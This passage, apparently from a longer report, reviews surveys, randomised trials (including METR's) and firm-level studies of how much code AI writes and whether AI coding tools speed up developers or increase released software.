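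Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026) covers 1,149 people surveyed in October 2025, who estimated on average that AI had "generated or significantly assisted" 42% of the code they committed. That wording includes work that JetBrains would put in its assisted group. Everyone in the sample had used AI in their job within the past year, so the survey left out the people most likely to answer zero. Some respondents managed developers and may have been guessing about other people's work. Respondents expected the share to reach 65% by 2027, and only 48% said they always check AI-generated code before committing it. Sonar sells software that checks code for faults, so it has a commercial interest in that last figure.

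An open survey of 7,258 web developers produced the highest of these averages. *The Most Concerning AI Risk of 2026* (2026), by the survey's author, reports that the share of code generated by AI tools rose from 28% in 2025 to 54% in 2026. The survey's introduction, quoted in beSpacific's *State of Web Dev AI survey* (2026), warns that people who already use and care about AI are more likely to fill in a questionnaire about it. That bias was probably present in both years, so the near-doubling may be more reliable than the 54%.

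### The DX series

DX sells software that measures how engineering teams work, and it publishes an AI share every quarter. People often cite 26.9% as its estimate for November 2025 to February 2026. According to DX's *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%* (2026), developers at more than 500 organisations reported the percentages themselves. This contradicts Lenz's *What percentage of code is written by AI in 2026?* (2026), which calls the 26.9% figure a direct measurement of AI-written code from a study of 4.2 million developers.

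DX asks how much merged code AI generated "without major human rewrites", a stricter test than Sonar's. DX's *AI assisted engineering Q4 impact report 2025* (2025) put the average at 22% across 266 companies, and the average for the first quarter of 2026 was 27.4%. DX's *State of AI Impact in Engineering* (2026) put the second quarter at 52.7% and the two earlier quarters at 24% and 34%, higher than DX first published. With either set of figures, the share roughly doubled in half a year, so the 26.9% figure was out of date within months.

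It is less clear what doubled, because DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026) treats the answers as estimates of how much coding work developers delegate to AI, not as literal measures of output. DX warns that developers may undercount what agents produce on their own, and may overcount if they think managers reward AI use. The 2025 data support this warning, since daily users attributed 24% of their merged code to AI and monthly users just over 20%. Someone who uses a tool once a month is unlikely to get a fifth of their code from it, so many respondents were presumably reporting a general impression.

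DX automatically records pull request size. Between July 2025 and June 2026, the median grew from 44 lines to 72, a 64% increase that the company describes as "nearly doubled". If AI is responsible for much of that growth, as DX believes, a developer who estimates AI's share by tasks will report a lower figure than one who estimates it by lines.

White papers from GitClear, a company that analyses code changes, report more duplicated code, and more code that developers soon rewrite, since Copilot's release. These findings cannot be used to estimate the share of code written by AI because, as Robbes and colleagues point out, GitClear's data do not show who used AI. The rise in duplication could have other causes, and even if AI caused all of it, the amount of duplicated code would not show how much code AI wrote.

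### Why the figures fall short of Google's

| Method | Population | Date | Unit | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier (Daniotti and colleagues) | US developers on public GitHub | end of 2024 | new or mostly rewritten Python functions | 29% |
| Traces (Robbes and colleagues) | 128,018 GitHub projects | February 2026 | projects with any sign of an agent | 22–29% |
| Marks (Amplifying) | public GitHub, 32 languages | October 2026 | pull requests | 30.1% |
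| Marks (Amplifying) | latest 1,990 public pull requests | late November 2026 | pull requests | 17.8% |
| Survey (Sonar) | 1,149 people who use AI at work | October 2025 | committed code, generated or significantly assisted | 42% |
| Survey (DX's *AI assisted engineering Q1 impact report*) | organisations that use DX | January–March 2026 | merged code without major rewrites | 27.4% |
| Survey (DX) | 500+ organisations that use DX | April–June 2026 | merged code without major rewrites | 52.7% |
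| Survey (JetBrains) | 15,000+ professional developers | May–July 2026 | work code fully generated by agents | 47% |
| Open survey (*The Most Concerning AI Risk of 2026*) | 7,258 web developers | 2026 | code generated by AI tools | 54% |

The date explains most of the gap for the older figures. Google announced just over 25% in October 2024, close to the 29% the classifier found among US developers at the end of that year, so the difference in dates could account for nearly all of the 46 points between 29% and 75%. Sonar's respondents answered in October 2025, around the time Google reported 50%, so the date could account for 25 of the 33 points between their 42% and 75%. EconoTimes compared the 42% and 75% figures in October 2026 and concluded that no one had measured the industry-wide share.

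Timing doesn't explain the gap between the mid-2026 surveys and Google's figure, since developers answered the surveys after Google's announcement. The definition of AI-written code could explain anywhere from none to all of the gap, depending on how much of the assisted code the models generated. JetBrains' 47% leaves out assisted code, but Google's formula counts the accepted suggestions in such code as AI-written. On the scaled averages, adding half of the assisted code to the agents' 42% gives 59%, and adding all of it gives 76%.

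Averaging over developers rather than code also lowers the result. Before adjusting for factors such as region, JetBrains gives each developer's percentage equal weight, however much code that developer writes. Its agentic coders, about 31% of the sample, attribute 84% of their code to agents. If each of them produced twice as much code as everyone else, the overall share would rise from 47% to about 55%. Nobody has published the real ratio, so this eight-point increase is only an illustration.

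Google's workforce is unusual too, since the company builds its own models and has pressed staff to use them. Looking only at keener users in the JetBrains survey raises the average by about as much as changing the weighting does. Cursor users, for example, attribute 58% of their code to agents, 11 points above the general figure. These adjustments overlap, because keen users may also write more code, so adding them would exaggerate their effect. Even so, any two could close a good part of the 28-point gap between JetBrains and Google.

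The low DX figure is harder to explain. In March 2026, at the end of the quarter in which DX's respondents reported 27.4%, Google's logs showed 68.62%, 41 points higher. DX later revised its figure to 34%, which closes about seven points of the gap. DX also excludes code that had major rewrites, which must account for some of the rest, and respondents who answered from habit may have been slow to notice how quickly their work was changing.

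At the lowest estimate, 17.8% of public pull requests carry marks, which is 57 points below Google's share, and the estimate is seven months newer. The most likely cause of the gap is that marks miss some of the agents' work. If developers on public GitHub relied on agents as much as JetBrains' respondents do, agents would have written about 47% of the code, and marks would be missing 17 to 29 points, depending on which of Amplifying's two shares is more accurate. That comparison mixes pull requests with percentages of code, and hobbyists with professionals, so it shows only that missing marks could plausibly explain about half of the gap.

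## Randomised experiments on coding speed

A high share of AI-written code shows that developers use the tools, but not that the tools save them time. Suppose developers at a company who use AI finish 30% more tasks than colleagues who don't. The AI may be responsible, but the most productive developers may also have signed up first, or people may turn to AI for easy tasks that would have gone quickly anyway.

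A randomised trial deals with both problems by randomly choosing which developers may use AI, or on which tasks, and then comparing the two groups. The groups will still differ a little by chance, but these differences don't consistently favour either group and matter less as the numbers grow. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, allowing for chance. If the range includes zero, the tool may make no difference.

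Reports of these trials use "faster" loosely. A developer who cuts a task from 100 minutes to 50 takes 50% less time but works at twice the speed. Most of the trials measure the change in time, even where the result is reported as "50% faster".

### Trials of early assistants

Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, ran what they believed was the first controlled experiment on AI tools in professional software development. In May and June 2022, just before Copilot's full launch, they hired 95 freelance programmers through the website Upwork and gave 45 of them, chosen at random, access to Copilot. All 95 were asked to write a simple web server in JavaScript that returned either the requested page or the right error. The researchers timed each participant until their code passed 12 automatic tests, which participants could see. Faster programmers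 earned more, from $20 for the slowest finishers to $160 for anyone who finished within half an hour.

Participants who finished the task with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, and those who finished without it took 161, so Copilot cut the time by 55.8%. The confidence interval is wide, from 21% to 89%. Four people, all without Copilot, took more than 300 minutes, but the result held when Peng and colleagues left them out.

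The task suited the tool very well. Participants started almost from scratch, with no large existing codebase to understand and no colleague to satisfy, and their instructions called the server a "toy". Models had probably seen many similar servers in training. Peng and colleagues did not assess code quality, and three of the four researchers worked for Copilot's makers, Microsoft and GitHub. Their figure is a reasonable estimate of what autocomplete could do in 2022 under favourable conditions, but a poor estimate of its effect on an ordinary working day.

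In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 full-time Google engineers one complex task like those they do in their jobs. The AI group had autocomplete, a tool for fitting pasted code into its new surroundings, and another that turns written instructions into code. They were about 21% faster, but the statistical support for that figure weakened after adjustment for other factors, according to *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026). Paradis and colleagues warned against assuming that the effect would carry over to other tools or later years.

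The largest trials followed people doing their normal jobs. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analysed experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company, covering 4,867 developers. Each company gave a random group early access to an autocomplete assistant. Across the three, the tool raised completed tasks by 26.08%, with a standard error of 10.3 points, which implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 46%. If developers worked the same hours on tasks of the same size, 26% more tasks would mean about 21% less time on each.

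The interval is wide even with thousands of developers, because some complete many times more tasks than others in any given month. The journal version of *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* reports that results varied across the three experiments, so 26% may not describe any one company well. Demirer told MIT Sloan that the companies had designed and run the experiments, and that the researchers only analysed the data. Less experienced developers adopted the tool more often and gained more from it.

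Counting completed tasks can also overstate output, because the count rises if an assistant leads people to split the same work into smaller pieces. Timing a fixed task avoids this problem.

### METR's 2025 trial

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, designed its trial to avoid both toy tasks and counts of output whose units can vary in size. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025), it recruited 16 experienced developers to work on open-source projects that they already helped to run. The projects had strict standards and, on average, were ten years old with 1.1 million lines of code. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years and made an average of 1,500 commits.

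Each developer listed real issues to work on, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each issue. Because the developer had already defined the work, AI could not change the result by changing what counted as a task.

On tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, developers could choose any tool, or none if they thought it wouldn't help. Most used Cursor, an IDE with a built-in chat and agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. On the other tasks, they could not use any generative AI, including autocomplete. They recorded their screens, submitted their work for the project's usual review, and reported their hours, including time spent on changes that reviewers asked for. METR paid them $150 an hour.

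The developers completed 246 issues, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, at an average of two hours each. Issues took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with an interval of 2% to 39% longer (METR, 2026). The raw averages differed by 34%, but the developers' forecasts showed that the issues with AI allowed were slightly harder, and Becker and colleagues corrected for this.

Becker and colleagues analysed 84 hours of screen recordings from 74 issues, labelling what developers were doing about every ten seconds. With AI, developers spent a smaller part of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent more of it prompting, waiting for output and checking it, and were also idle a little more often. They accepted fewer than 44% of the model's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up AI code.

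Becker and colleagues then went through 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five of them:

- developers were too optimistic about AI, and so used it where it didn't help;
- they knew their projects so well that there was little for AI to add;
- the projects were large and complicated;
- the models' output was unreliable;
- the models lacked knowledge that the maintainers had never written down.

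The slowdown was larger on the issues that developers knew best, which fits the second explanation. Inexperience with the tools seems to matter less. The 44% who had used Cursor before lost about as much time as the newcomers, and nobody clearly improved over their first 30 to 50 hours with it. However, sixteen people are too few for firm conclusions about subgroups, as Becker and colleagues acknowledge.

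Becker and colleagues rightly caution against concluding from this that AI tools slowed down programmers in general. They think AI could well have produced a large gain on a new project or in unfamiliar code. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* estimates that, if the effect of AI varies between settings as much as effects do in medical and economic trials, repeats of METR's experiment could show anything from 55% less time on tasks to 193% more, with a 66–79% probability of a slowdown.

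*Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) compares the METR and Copilot trials and attributes their opposite results to the complexity of the task. That explanation is plausible, but the trials also differed in the tools, the participants' experience and their familiarity with the code, and two trials can't show which of these differences was responsible.

### Felt speed and measured speed

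Developers in METR's trial took 19% longer with AI than without it, but they did not notice the slowdown. They had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20%.

Experts' predictions were less accurate. Becker and colleagues asked 34 economists and 54 machine learning specialists to predict the result, and offered to pay them for accuracy. On average, the economists predicted a time saving of 39% and the machine learning specialists 38%.

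The developers were reasonably good at predicting which issues would take longer, with a correlation between forecast and actual time of about 0.6 whether or not they used AI. But they misjudged how AI would affect their speed. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and they may have taken this as a sign that they were working faster, though Becker and colleagues class the evidence for this as unclear. Developers also do each task only once, so they can't compare its time with and without AI.

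People can also underestimate how much AI tools speed up coding. In the Copilot trial, participants guessed that the tool gave them a 35% gain, well below the measured one. The control group, who had only watched a one-minute video about Copilot, gave the same average estimate as the people who had just used it for an hour. Both groups were probably reporting a general impression of AI. Subtracting a standard amount for optimism therefore won't correct a survey of perceived gains.

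Survey respondents may also be reporting something other than what a trial measures. In a May 2026 survey, METR (2026) asked separately about speed, meaning how long tasks take, and value, meaning what the respondent's team would find worthwhile. The 349 technical workers reported that AI had multiplied the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 times, though METR gives reasons to doubt the size of this effect. Gains in speed and value can differ when AI changes which tasks people take on. Suppose a developer never built charts of her test results because each would have taken her a working day. With an agent it takes an hour, so she builds one. She finishes the task eight times as fast, but if the chart is worth only slightly more than an hour of her time, she gains very little.

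### The follow-up, and the tasks that went missing

METR began a second trial in August 2025, as agents such as Claude Code and Codex were spreading among open-source developers. Becker, Rush and colleagues reported the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined, some from smaller and younger projects. Together they worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. METR randomised the tasks as in the first trial, but paid $50 an hour.

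The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, and METR called the data an unreliable signal of how much AI was helping. Taken at face value, the estimates would mean that the returning group went from a clear slowdown to a probable gain within a year.

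The main problem was that some developers and tasks were left out before randomisation. More developers than before declined to take part, because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR they were holding back some tasks for the same reason. One developer admitted avoiding issues that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand.

For example, a developer might have ten tasks that would each take her 100 minutes by hand. AI saves 5 minutes on each of seven tasks and 70 minutes on each of the other three.

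| Tasks | Without AI | With AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven ordinary tasks | 700 minutes | 665 minutes | 5% |
| Three tasks that suit AI | 300 minutes | 90 minutes | 70% |
| All ten | 1,000 minutes | 755 minutes | 24.5% |

If a developer submits all ten of her tasks, the trial will measure a saving of about 24.5%, allowing for chance. If she withholds the three that suit AI because the coin flip might require her to do them by hand, the trial will measure 5%. The coin flip is still valid, and 5% is correct for the seven tasks it covered, but it understates the saving across all ten. Recruiting a thousand more developers who behave as she does would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error. Similarly, if the developers who gain most from AI don't take part, the average among those who do will be too low.

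The pay cut probably made this worse, since more people might have accepted working without AI at $150 an hour. After randomisation, some developers were less likely to finish a task once they learned that they couldn't use AI for it, and one finished none of those tasks, so the two groups no longer contained the same mix of work. Agents also made time harder to record, because a developer who starts an agent on one issue and fixes another while she waits has to decide which issue to record the time under.

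METR concluded that its estimates were likely to be lower bounds, and that AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, though it could not establish from its data how much more. A sceptic could reply that the tasks developers held back might have shown no more of a gain than the rest. Developers held them back because they expected AI to help most with them, and in the first trial their expectations about AI were badly wrong.

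The trial's own data give some help here, because developers had forecast their time on each task before the coin flip. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a blogger's reanalysis, found a saving of 6% over all tasks. On tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, the saving was 12%, against 5% on the rest. So the forecasts did carry some information, and the withheld tasks would probably have raised the average. But a gap of seven points is nothing like the tenfold gain that the developer quoted above expected. (TFD tried several cut-offs before settling on an hour, looking for a large difference, so even seven points may be generous.)

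TFD also made a rough correction for everything that was missing, which raised the estimated saving from 6% to 20%. Much of the increase comes from assuming that the absent developers resembled the one participant with the largest estimated gain, 25%. TFD chose assumptions that favour large gains, and does not present 20% as a best guess.

### Other evidence from 2026

New trials with a no-AI group now face the same reluctance that METR met, and those that have appeared are small. *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026) compares 62 developers who used AI with 14 who didn't, on Python and Java tasks with a 25-minute limit. The AI group completed every part of the work more often. With so few people in the no-AI group and such short tasks, the study adds little to the findings of the web server experiment.

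*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined 14 studies of productivity published between 2022 and 2025, ten of them randomised. It reported standardised effects, which are the difference between the groups divided by how much individual results typically vary. The overall effect was 0.33, a moderate gain. The effect was 0.73 in laboratory settings, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects, and the last two do not differ reliably from zero. Maier and colleagues infer that the gains shrink considerably in realistic conditions.

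Part of that shrinkage may come from the unit, because a standardised effect is the time saved divided by the standard deviation of task times. Suppose AI saves 20 minutes on tasks that average 100 minutes. In a laboratory, where everyone does the same task, the standard deviation might be 25 minutes, which gives an effect of 0.8. In real work, where tasks can take ten minutes or all day, it might be 100 minutes, and the same saving gives an effect of 0.2. A near-zero effect in open-source projects is therefore weaker evidence of no benefit than it looks.

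Maier and colleagues also found that the combined estimate changed little as they added newer studies, and suggest that better models may not be driving the gains. That seems premature, because a running average that keeps every early Copilot study will respond slowly to a change, and the latest studies in it date from 2025.

### A trial between two models

METR had listed several ways to get round the missing tasks, including a return to a fixed task, so that developers could not choose which work to submit. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published on 30 November, describes a pilot of this design. Every participant had eight hours of active working time to make a script for fine-tuning a model (training it further on new data) run as fast as possible. Participants were randomly assigned to use either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6, and no group had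 to work without AI.

People working with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a reported speed-up of 1.8 times.

The pilot's headline figure of 1.8 compares people's speed with Fable 5 to their speed with Opus 4.6. It does not show how much faster people work with Fable 5 than without AI, because the pilot did not measure how Opus 4.6 compares with working by hand. If Opus 4.6 already made people 1.25 times as fast as working by hand on this task, Fable 5 would make them about 2.25 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 slowed them to 0.8 times their normal speed, Fable 5 would bring them to only about 1.4 times.

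The task also has a clear score, the script's running time, so an agent can try a change, measure the result and try again. Much software work has no such measure. METR publishes the pilot as a research note, a format for unpolished findings that get less review than its full papers. Even so, a gap this large between two models from the same company in the same year is a good reason not to apply the results from early 2025 to current tools.

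| Trial | Participants and work | Comparison | Result with AI, or with the newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, 2022 | 95 freelancers, one small web server | Copilot or no Copilot | 55.8% less time (21% to 89% less) |
| Paradis and colleagues, 2024 | 96 Google engineers, one complex task | three AI features or none | about 21% faster |
| Cui and colleagues, published 2025 | 4,867 developers, normal work | autocomplete or none | 26% more completed tasks (about 6% to 46% more) |
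| METR, early 2025 | 16 maintainers, 246 of their own tasks | AI allowed or not | 19% more time (2% to 39% more) |
| METR, late 2025, returning developers | 10 maintainers, their own tasks | AI allowed or not | 18% less time (38% less to 9% more) |
| METR, late 2025, new developers | 47 developers, their own tasks | AI allowed or not | 4% less time (15% less to 9% more) |
| METR, November 2026 | one fixed optimisation task | Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 | 1.8 times as fast as with Opus 4.6 |

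### Time saved and code written

None of these trials measured what share of the code the models wrote, and that share cannot be calculated from the time saved. Suppose a change takes a developer 100 minutes, of which she spends 20 typing code and 80 finding the fault, testing the fix and answering her reviewer. If an agent writes every line, but she needs 15 minutes to describe the task and check the agent's work, she saves only 5% of her time even though AI wrote all of the code. Conversely, a chatbot that explains an error message may save an hour without writing any code.

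In METR's first trial, Becker and colleagues found that AI made developers 19% slower, but that they produced 47% more lines for each hour of forecast work when they could use it. If they typed as many lines as they would have by hand, and models wrote only the extra, then models wrote 47 of every 147 lines, or 32%. The true share was presumably higher, since models must have replaced some of the typing. The extra lines might have been useful tests, unplanned features, or wordier code.

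In one of METR's *Notes*, from July 2026, Thomas Kwa starts from the eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's staff merge per day and argues that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents have more than doubled what the company's researchers get done. Even on this favourable reading, code may similarly have grown several times as much as useful work.

How much code developers hand over to AI may not depend on speed. Many participants in the first METR trial kept using Cursor afterwards, although it had made them slower, and by late 2025 a growing number of developers would not give up AI on half their tasks even for $50 an hour. These developers will probably keep giving work to agents, and the share of AI-written code will rise as they do, whether or not trials find that AI makes them faster.

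## Studies of working developers and firms: from code written to software released

The trials measured how long developers took to complete single tasks. A company that buys AI tools also wants the extra code to become working software that reaches its users. Two large studies from 2026 followed people and firms through their ordinary work, before and after they adopted AI, and both found that code grew much more than finished software. The researchers could not assign the tools at random, so the results depend on how well they estimated what would have happened without AI.

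### Following developers from lines to releases

Demirer and colleagues used public GitHub records and confidential Microsoft data on Copilot to study more than 100,000 developers. To determine when each developer started using autocomplete, they used the start of a Copilot subscription in 2022, when Copilot had no other AI features. For Claude Code, they used the developer's first commit to its instruction file, CLAUDE.md. For agents that work alone, they used the first pull request that GitHub's agent or Codex opened for that developer.

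The researchers paired each adopter with a developer who had never adopted any of the tools, had been active at the same point one year earlier, and had made a similar number of commits in the preceding 11 weeks. The one-year gap deals with two problems. Many developers use AI without leaving a public trace, so a comparison group from the same year would include hidden users and make AI look less useful. Developers who still avoided AI in 2025 may also have been less active overall, which would make AI look more useful.

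If a developer's weekly commits rose from ten before she installed Claude Code to 24 six months later, while those of her match from the previous year rose from ten to 11, the estimate for the pair would be 140% minus 10%, or 130 percentage points. Demirer and colleagues averaged these estimates over all the pairs. They relied mainly on weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, because people experiment heavily with a new tool before settling down.

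| Level | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Agents that work alone | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | about 1,630% |
| Files | 51% | 187% | 52% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | about 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | about 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | about 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not measured | 30% |

Commits rose by 40% with the first generation of tools, by 140% with the first two and by 180% with all three. Projects rose by only about 50% and releases by 30%.

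The sums combine different groups of people, since the estimates for each generation of tools come from its own adopters. Before adoption, the autocomplete users of 2022 averaged about 18 commits a week and the agent users of 2025 about six. If the gains compound instead of adding, commits rise by about 230% and releases by 33%, so commits still rise much more than releases.

Demirer and colleagues accept that agents may write wordier code, which could inflate the counts of lines and files. Wordiness does not change the number of commits, pull requests or releases, however, and the narrowing also appears in those counts. The average number of lines per commit did not fall, which suggests that developers were not splitting the same work into more commits. Splitting would also have inflated the counts at the higher levels, which would hide the narrowing.

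The 30% figure for releases is harder to defend. Demirer and colleagues counted how many of a developer's recent projects published at least one release in a given week, so a release with ten new features counts the same as one with a single small fix. Many websites never publish releases on GitHub because their owners put new code straight onto their servers. The calculation also excluded anyone with no releases in the weeks before adoption, which reduced the Claude Code group from about 17,000 people to 2,800. The 30% therefore describes only how often people who already published regularly released software, and they may also have put more into each release.

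The estimates stop in early 2026. Among people who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks, the effect on commits was fairly steady until Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, then rose sharply. Early Copilot users, whose model did not change over the period, showed no similar rise. Demirer and colleagues infer that the effect grew more because of better models than because of practice. If so, the effect on coding is probably larger now, given how much faster people worked with Fable 5 than with Opus 4.6 in METR's pilot.

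### The test on two tools without AI

People may adopt a tool because they are about to be busy. For example, a developer might install Claude Code when starting a large project that would have brought extra commits anyway.

To see how much this matters, Demirer and colleagues repeated the analysis on two tools without AI. GitHub Pro is a paid subscription with extra features for working together. Docker packages a program with everything it needs, so it runs the same on any machine. Docker is a good comparison for Claude Code because the researchers detected both in the same way. For Docker, they looked for a developer's first commit to a file called a Dockerfile.

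Commits rose 137% in the first week with GitHub Pro and 413% in the first week with Docker, but both spikes faded within about five weeks. By weeks 21 to 30, the effect was 14% for GitHub Pro, too small to distinguish from zero, and 23% for Docker. The effect of supervised agents was 109%. Even if Docker's whole 23% reflects busy spells rather than higher productivity, subtracting it leaves the agents with an effect of about 86 percentage points. In plain counts of commits, Docker had no detectable effect, while Claude Code users made about four more commits a week.

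The test is less reassuring at other levels:

| Level | GitHub Pro | Docker | Autocomplete | Supervised agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | 179% | 183% | 228% | 741% |
| Files | 26% | 68% | 51% | 187% |
| Commits | 14% | 23% | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | −23% | 22% | 11% | 65% |
| Releases | 8% | 12% | 10% | 20% |

Demirer and colleagues describe the effects of the non-AI tools as much smaller at every level. That is mostly true compared with agents, but Docker had larger effects than autocomplete on files, pull requests and releases. GitHub Pro, which does not write code, was associated with a 179% rise in lines changed, so line counts in this kind of data can change a lot for reasons unrelated to AI.

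For releases, subtracting Docker's 12% from the agents' 20% leaves eight points, with a margin of error of about ten points either way. This subtraction could understate the agents' effect, because Docker may really help people publish software. But the evidence that agents increase releases is much weaker than the evidence that they increase commits, and any correction for busy spells would widen that gap.

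### New apps without more use

Software can also reach users without a GitHub release, so Demirer and colleagues examined four places where people publish programs. New iPhone and iPad apps in Apple's store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026. Launches in Google's Android store fell for years, to 42,000 in January 2025, then recovered to about 60,000. SourceForge, an older site for desktop programs, showed no change.

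The researchers then added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps attracted in their first three months. If the extra apps had found users, this total should have risen. It stayed roughly flat for Apple and Android and fell for Chrome, where it had already been falling before agents arrived. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025. The share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

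Demirer and colleagues conclude from this that the extra apps did not even help people find something better suited to them, which seems too strong. If monthly launches on Apple's store had doubled from 40,000 to 80,000 while the share with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%, the number with at least ten would still have grown from 8,400 to 11,200. Someone who builds an app for her choir may also be delighted with it even if it never gets ten ratings. But flat totals rule out a large new audience.

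The paper offers two explanations but cannot establish which is right. The extra apps may be worse than earlier ones, because easier coding leads people to publish ideas they would once have abandoned. Or they may be just as good but compete for the same limited attention. The figures also leave out software that companies write for their own use, which the other study covers.

### Finished work at 718 firms

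Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied firms that use Jellyfish, a service that tracks the work of engineering teams. Their data cover about 300 million events from January 2021 to March 2026, including commits, reviews, and entries in calendars and in Jira, a task-tracking program.

The comparison relies on firms adopting AI at different times. Suppose one firm starts using agents in June 2025 and another in January 2026. Changes at the second firm between June and December suggest what would have happened at the first without agents. This works only if the two firms would otherwise have followed similar trends, but ambitious firms that were already speeding up may buy new tools sooner. Chen and Stratton reply that the time needed for security checks, legal approval and small trials varies widely between firms, for reasons that probably have little to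 do with growth. That is plausible, though no data can prove it.

AI assistants (autocomplete and chat) raised lines of code by 12%, commits by 9% and pull requests by 5%, but only the effect on commits was statistically significant. Agents raised lines of code by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%, and all three effects were significant.

To measure finished work, Chen and Stratton counted resolved Jira issues, which teams close once the code is in use, and "epics", which are whole features or projects. Both rose slightly after firms adopted agents, but the increases could be due to chance. The estimates rule out a gain above 12% but not a smaller one, such as 8%, so we can't conclude that agents added nothing.

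The same number of issues does not seem to have represented more work. Chen and Stratton trained a model to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue, and the average prediction did not change.

Chen and Stratton traced the lost gains to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, a larger share of changes needed revision, and reviewers left more comments. Reviewers also raised more objections to the AI-written changes in Google's logs. In January 2026, Jellyfish summarised an earlier version of the research, covering 500 companies, and reported that code quality did not seem to be suffering. By August, the extra revisions and comments made that claim harder to defend, at least for agents. Jellyfish sells its service to firms like those studied, but Chen and Stratton state that the company checked the paper only for confidential data.

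Firms did not employ noticeably fewer people after adopting agents, either. Chen and Stratton measured total employment from LinkedIn profiles and counted engineers by their activity in Jellyfish. The estimated change in total employment was close to zero, and precise enough to rule out a fall of more than 2.9%. The estimate for engineers was much less precise and rules out only falls of more than 13.8%, so the results are consistent with a firm of 100 engineers losing 13 of them because of AI.

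Employment may also respond slowly. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, ask whether firms adjust through hiring or departures, and whether gradually or at once. If 10% of a firm's engineers leave each year and the firm stops replacing them, its engineering staff will shrink by only about 5% in six months, a drop that could easily go undetected in Chen and Stratton's data. When Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives, the companies on balance expected small near-term job losses from AI. Larger companies were more inclined to cut routine clerical jobs, and smaller ones to add technical jobs.

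### Why the estimates are so far apart

Supervised agents raised commits by 109% in one study, and agents raised them by 20% in the other.

Part of the gap comes from how the studies define AI adoption. Demirer and colleagues followed people known to have used a tool, while Chen and Stratton followed whole firms, including engineers who never opened it, which they say probably explains their smaller estimates. In earlier work with Jellyfish data, Chen and Stratton dated adoption from a firm's first business licence for Copilot or Cursor. If only a quarter of a firm's engineers use an agent, and each makes 80% more commits, the firm's total rises by 20%.

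The way gains are averaged matters at least as much. Demirer and colleagues calculate a percentage gain for each developer and give every developer equal weight. If one person goes from two commits a week to six and another from 50 to 55, their gains of 200% and 10% average 105%, but their combined output rises only 17%, from 52 commits to 61. In the real data, supervised agents raised commits by about 1,285% among the least active tenth of developers, 25% among the second most active tenth, and only 12% among the most active tenth, who produce much of the code. Firms employ many full-time programmers, so these figures make Chen and Stratton's 20% much less surprising.

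The two studies also cover different code. Public GitHub holds many small personal projects, where an agent can add thousands of lines without anybody's approval. Using GitHub's internal data from November 2025, Demirer and colleagues found that public records identified only 24% of the people who used GitHub's autonomous agents. Those users did 73% of their agent work in public, so the records describe them fairly well but may not represent people who used the agents only in private.

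Michels and colleagues conjecture that AI improves productivity on new code, but that the gains shrink or reverse on mature code. This would explain much of the disagreement between productivity studies. Chen and Stratton's smaller figures and the slowdown in METR's first trial fit the conjecture, but they also fit the other explanations. Michels and colleagues acknowledge that no study in their review was designed to test the conjecture.

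Finally, the estimates may differ partly because of the comparison groups. Engineers at a firm that has not yet bought an agent can still use one through a personal account. In Chen and Stratton's study, their extra commits would make the measured difference between adopters and non-adopters too small. Demirer and colleagues avoid this problem with their one-year gap.

If agents wrote only the extra lines, as assumed for METR's first trial, they would have written 23% of the code after a 30% rise in lines and 88% after a 741% rise. But the 88% comes from an average in which a nearly inactive hobbyist counts as much as a full-time engineer.

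### The bottleneck model

Suppose the developers at the shop with the postcode fault used to write 10 changes a week, and their colleagues had time to review 12. With an agent, the developers write 20. If every change must be reviewed and nobody has more time to do it, the shop can release at most 12 changes a week, and a faster agent will only lengthen the queue for review.

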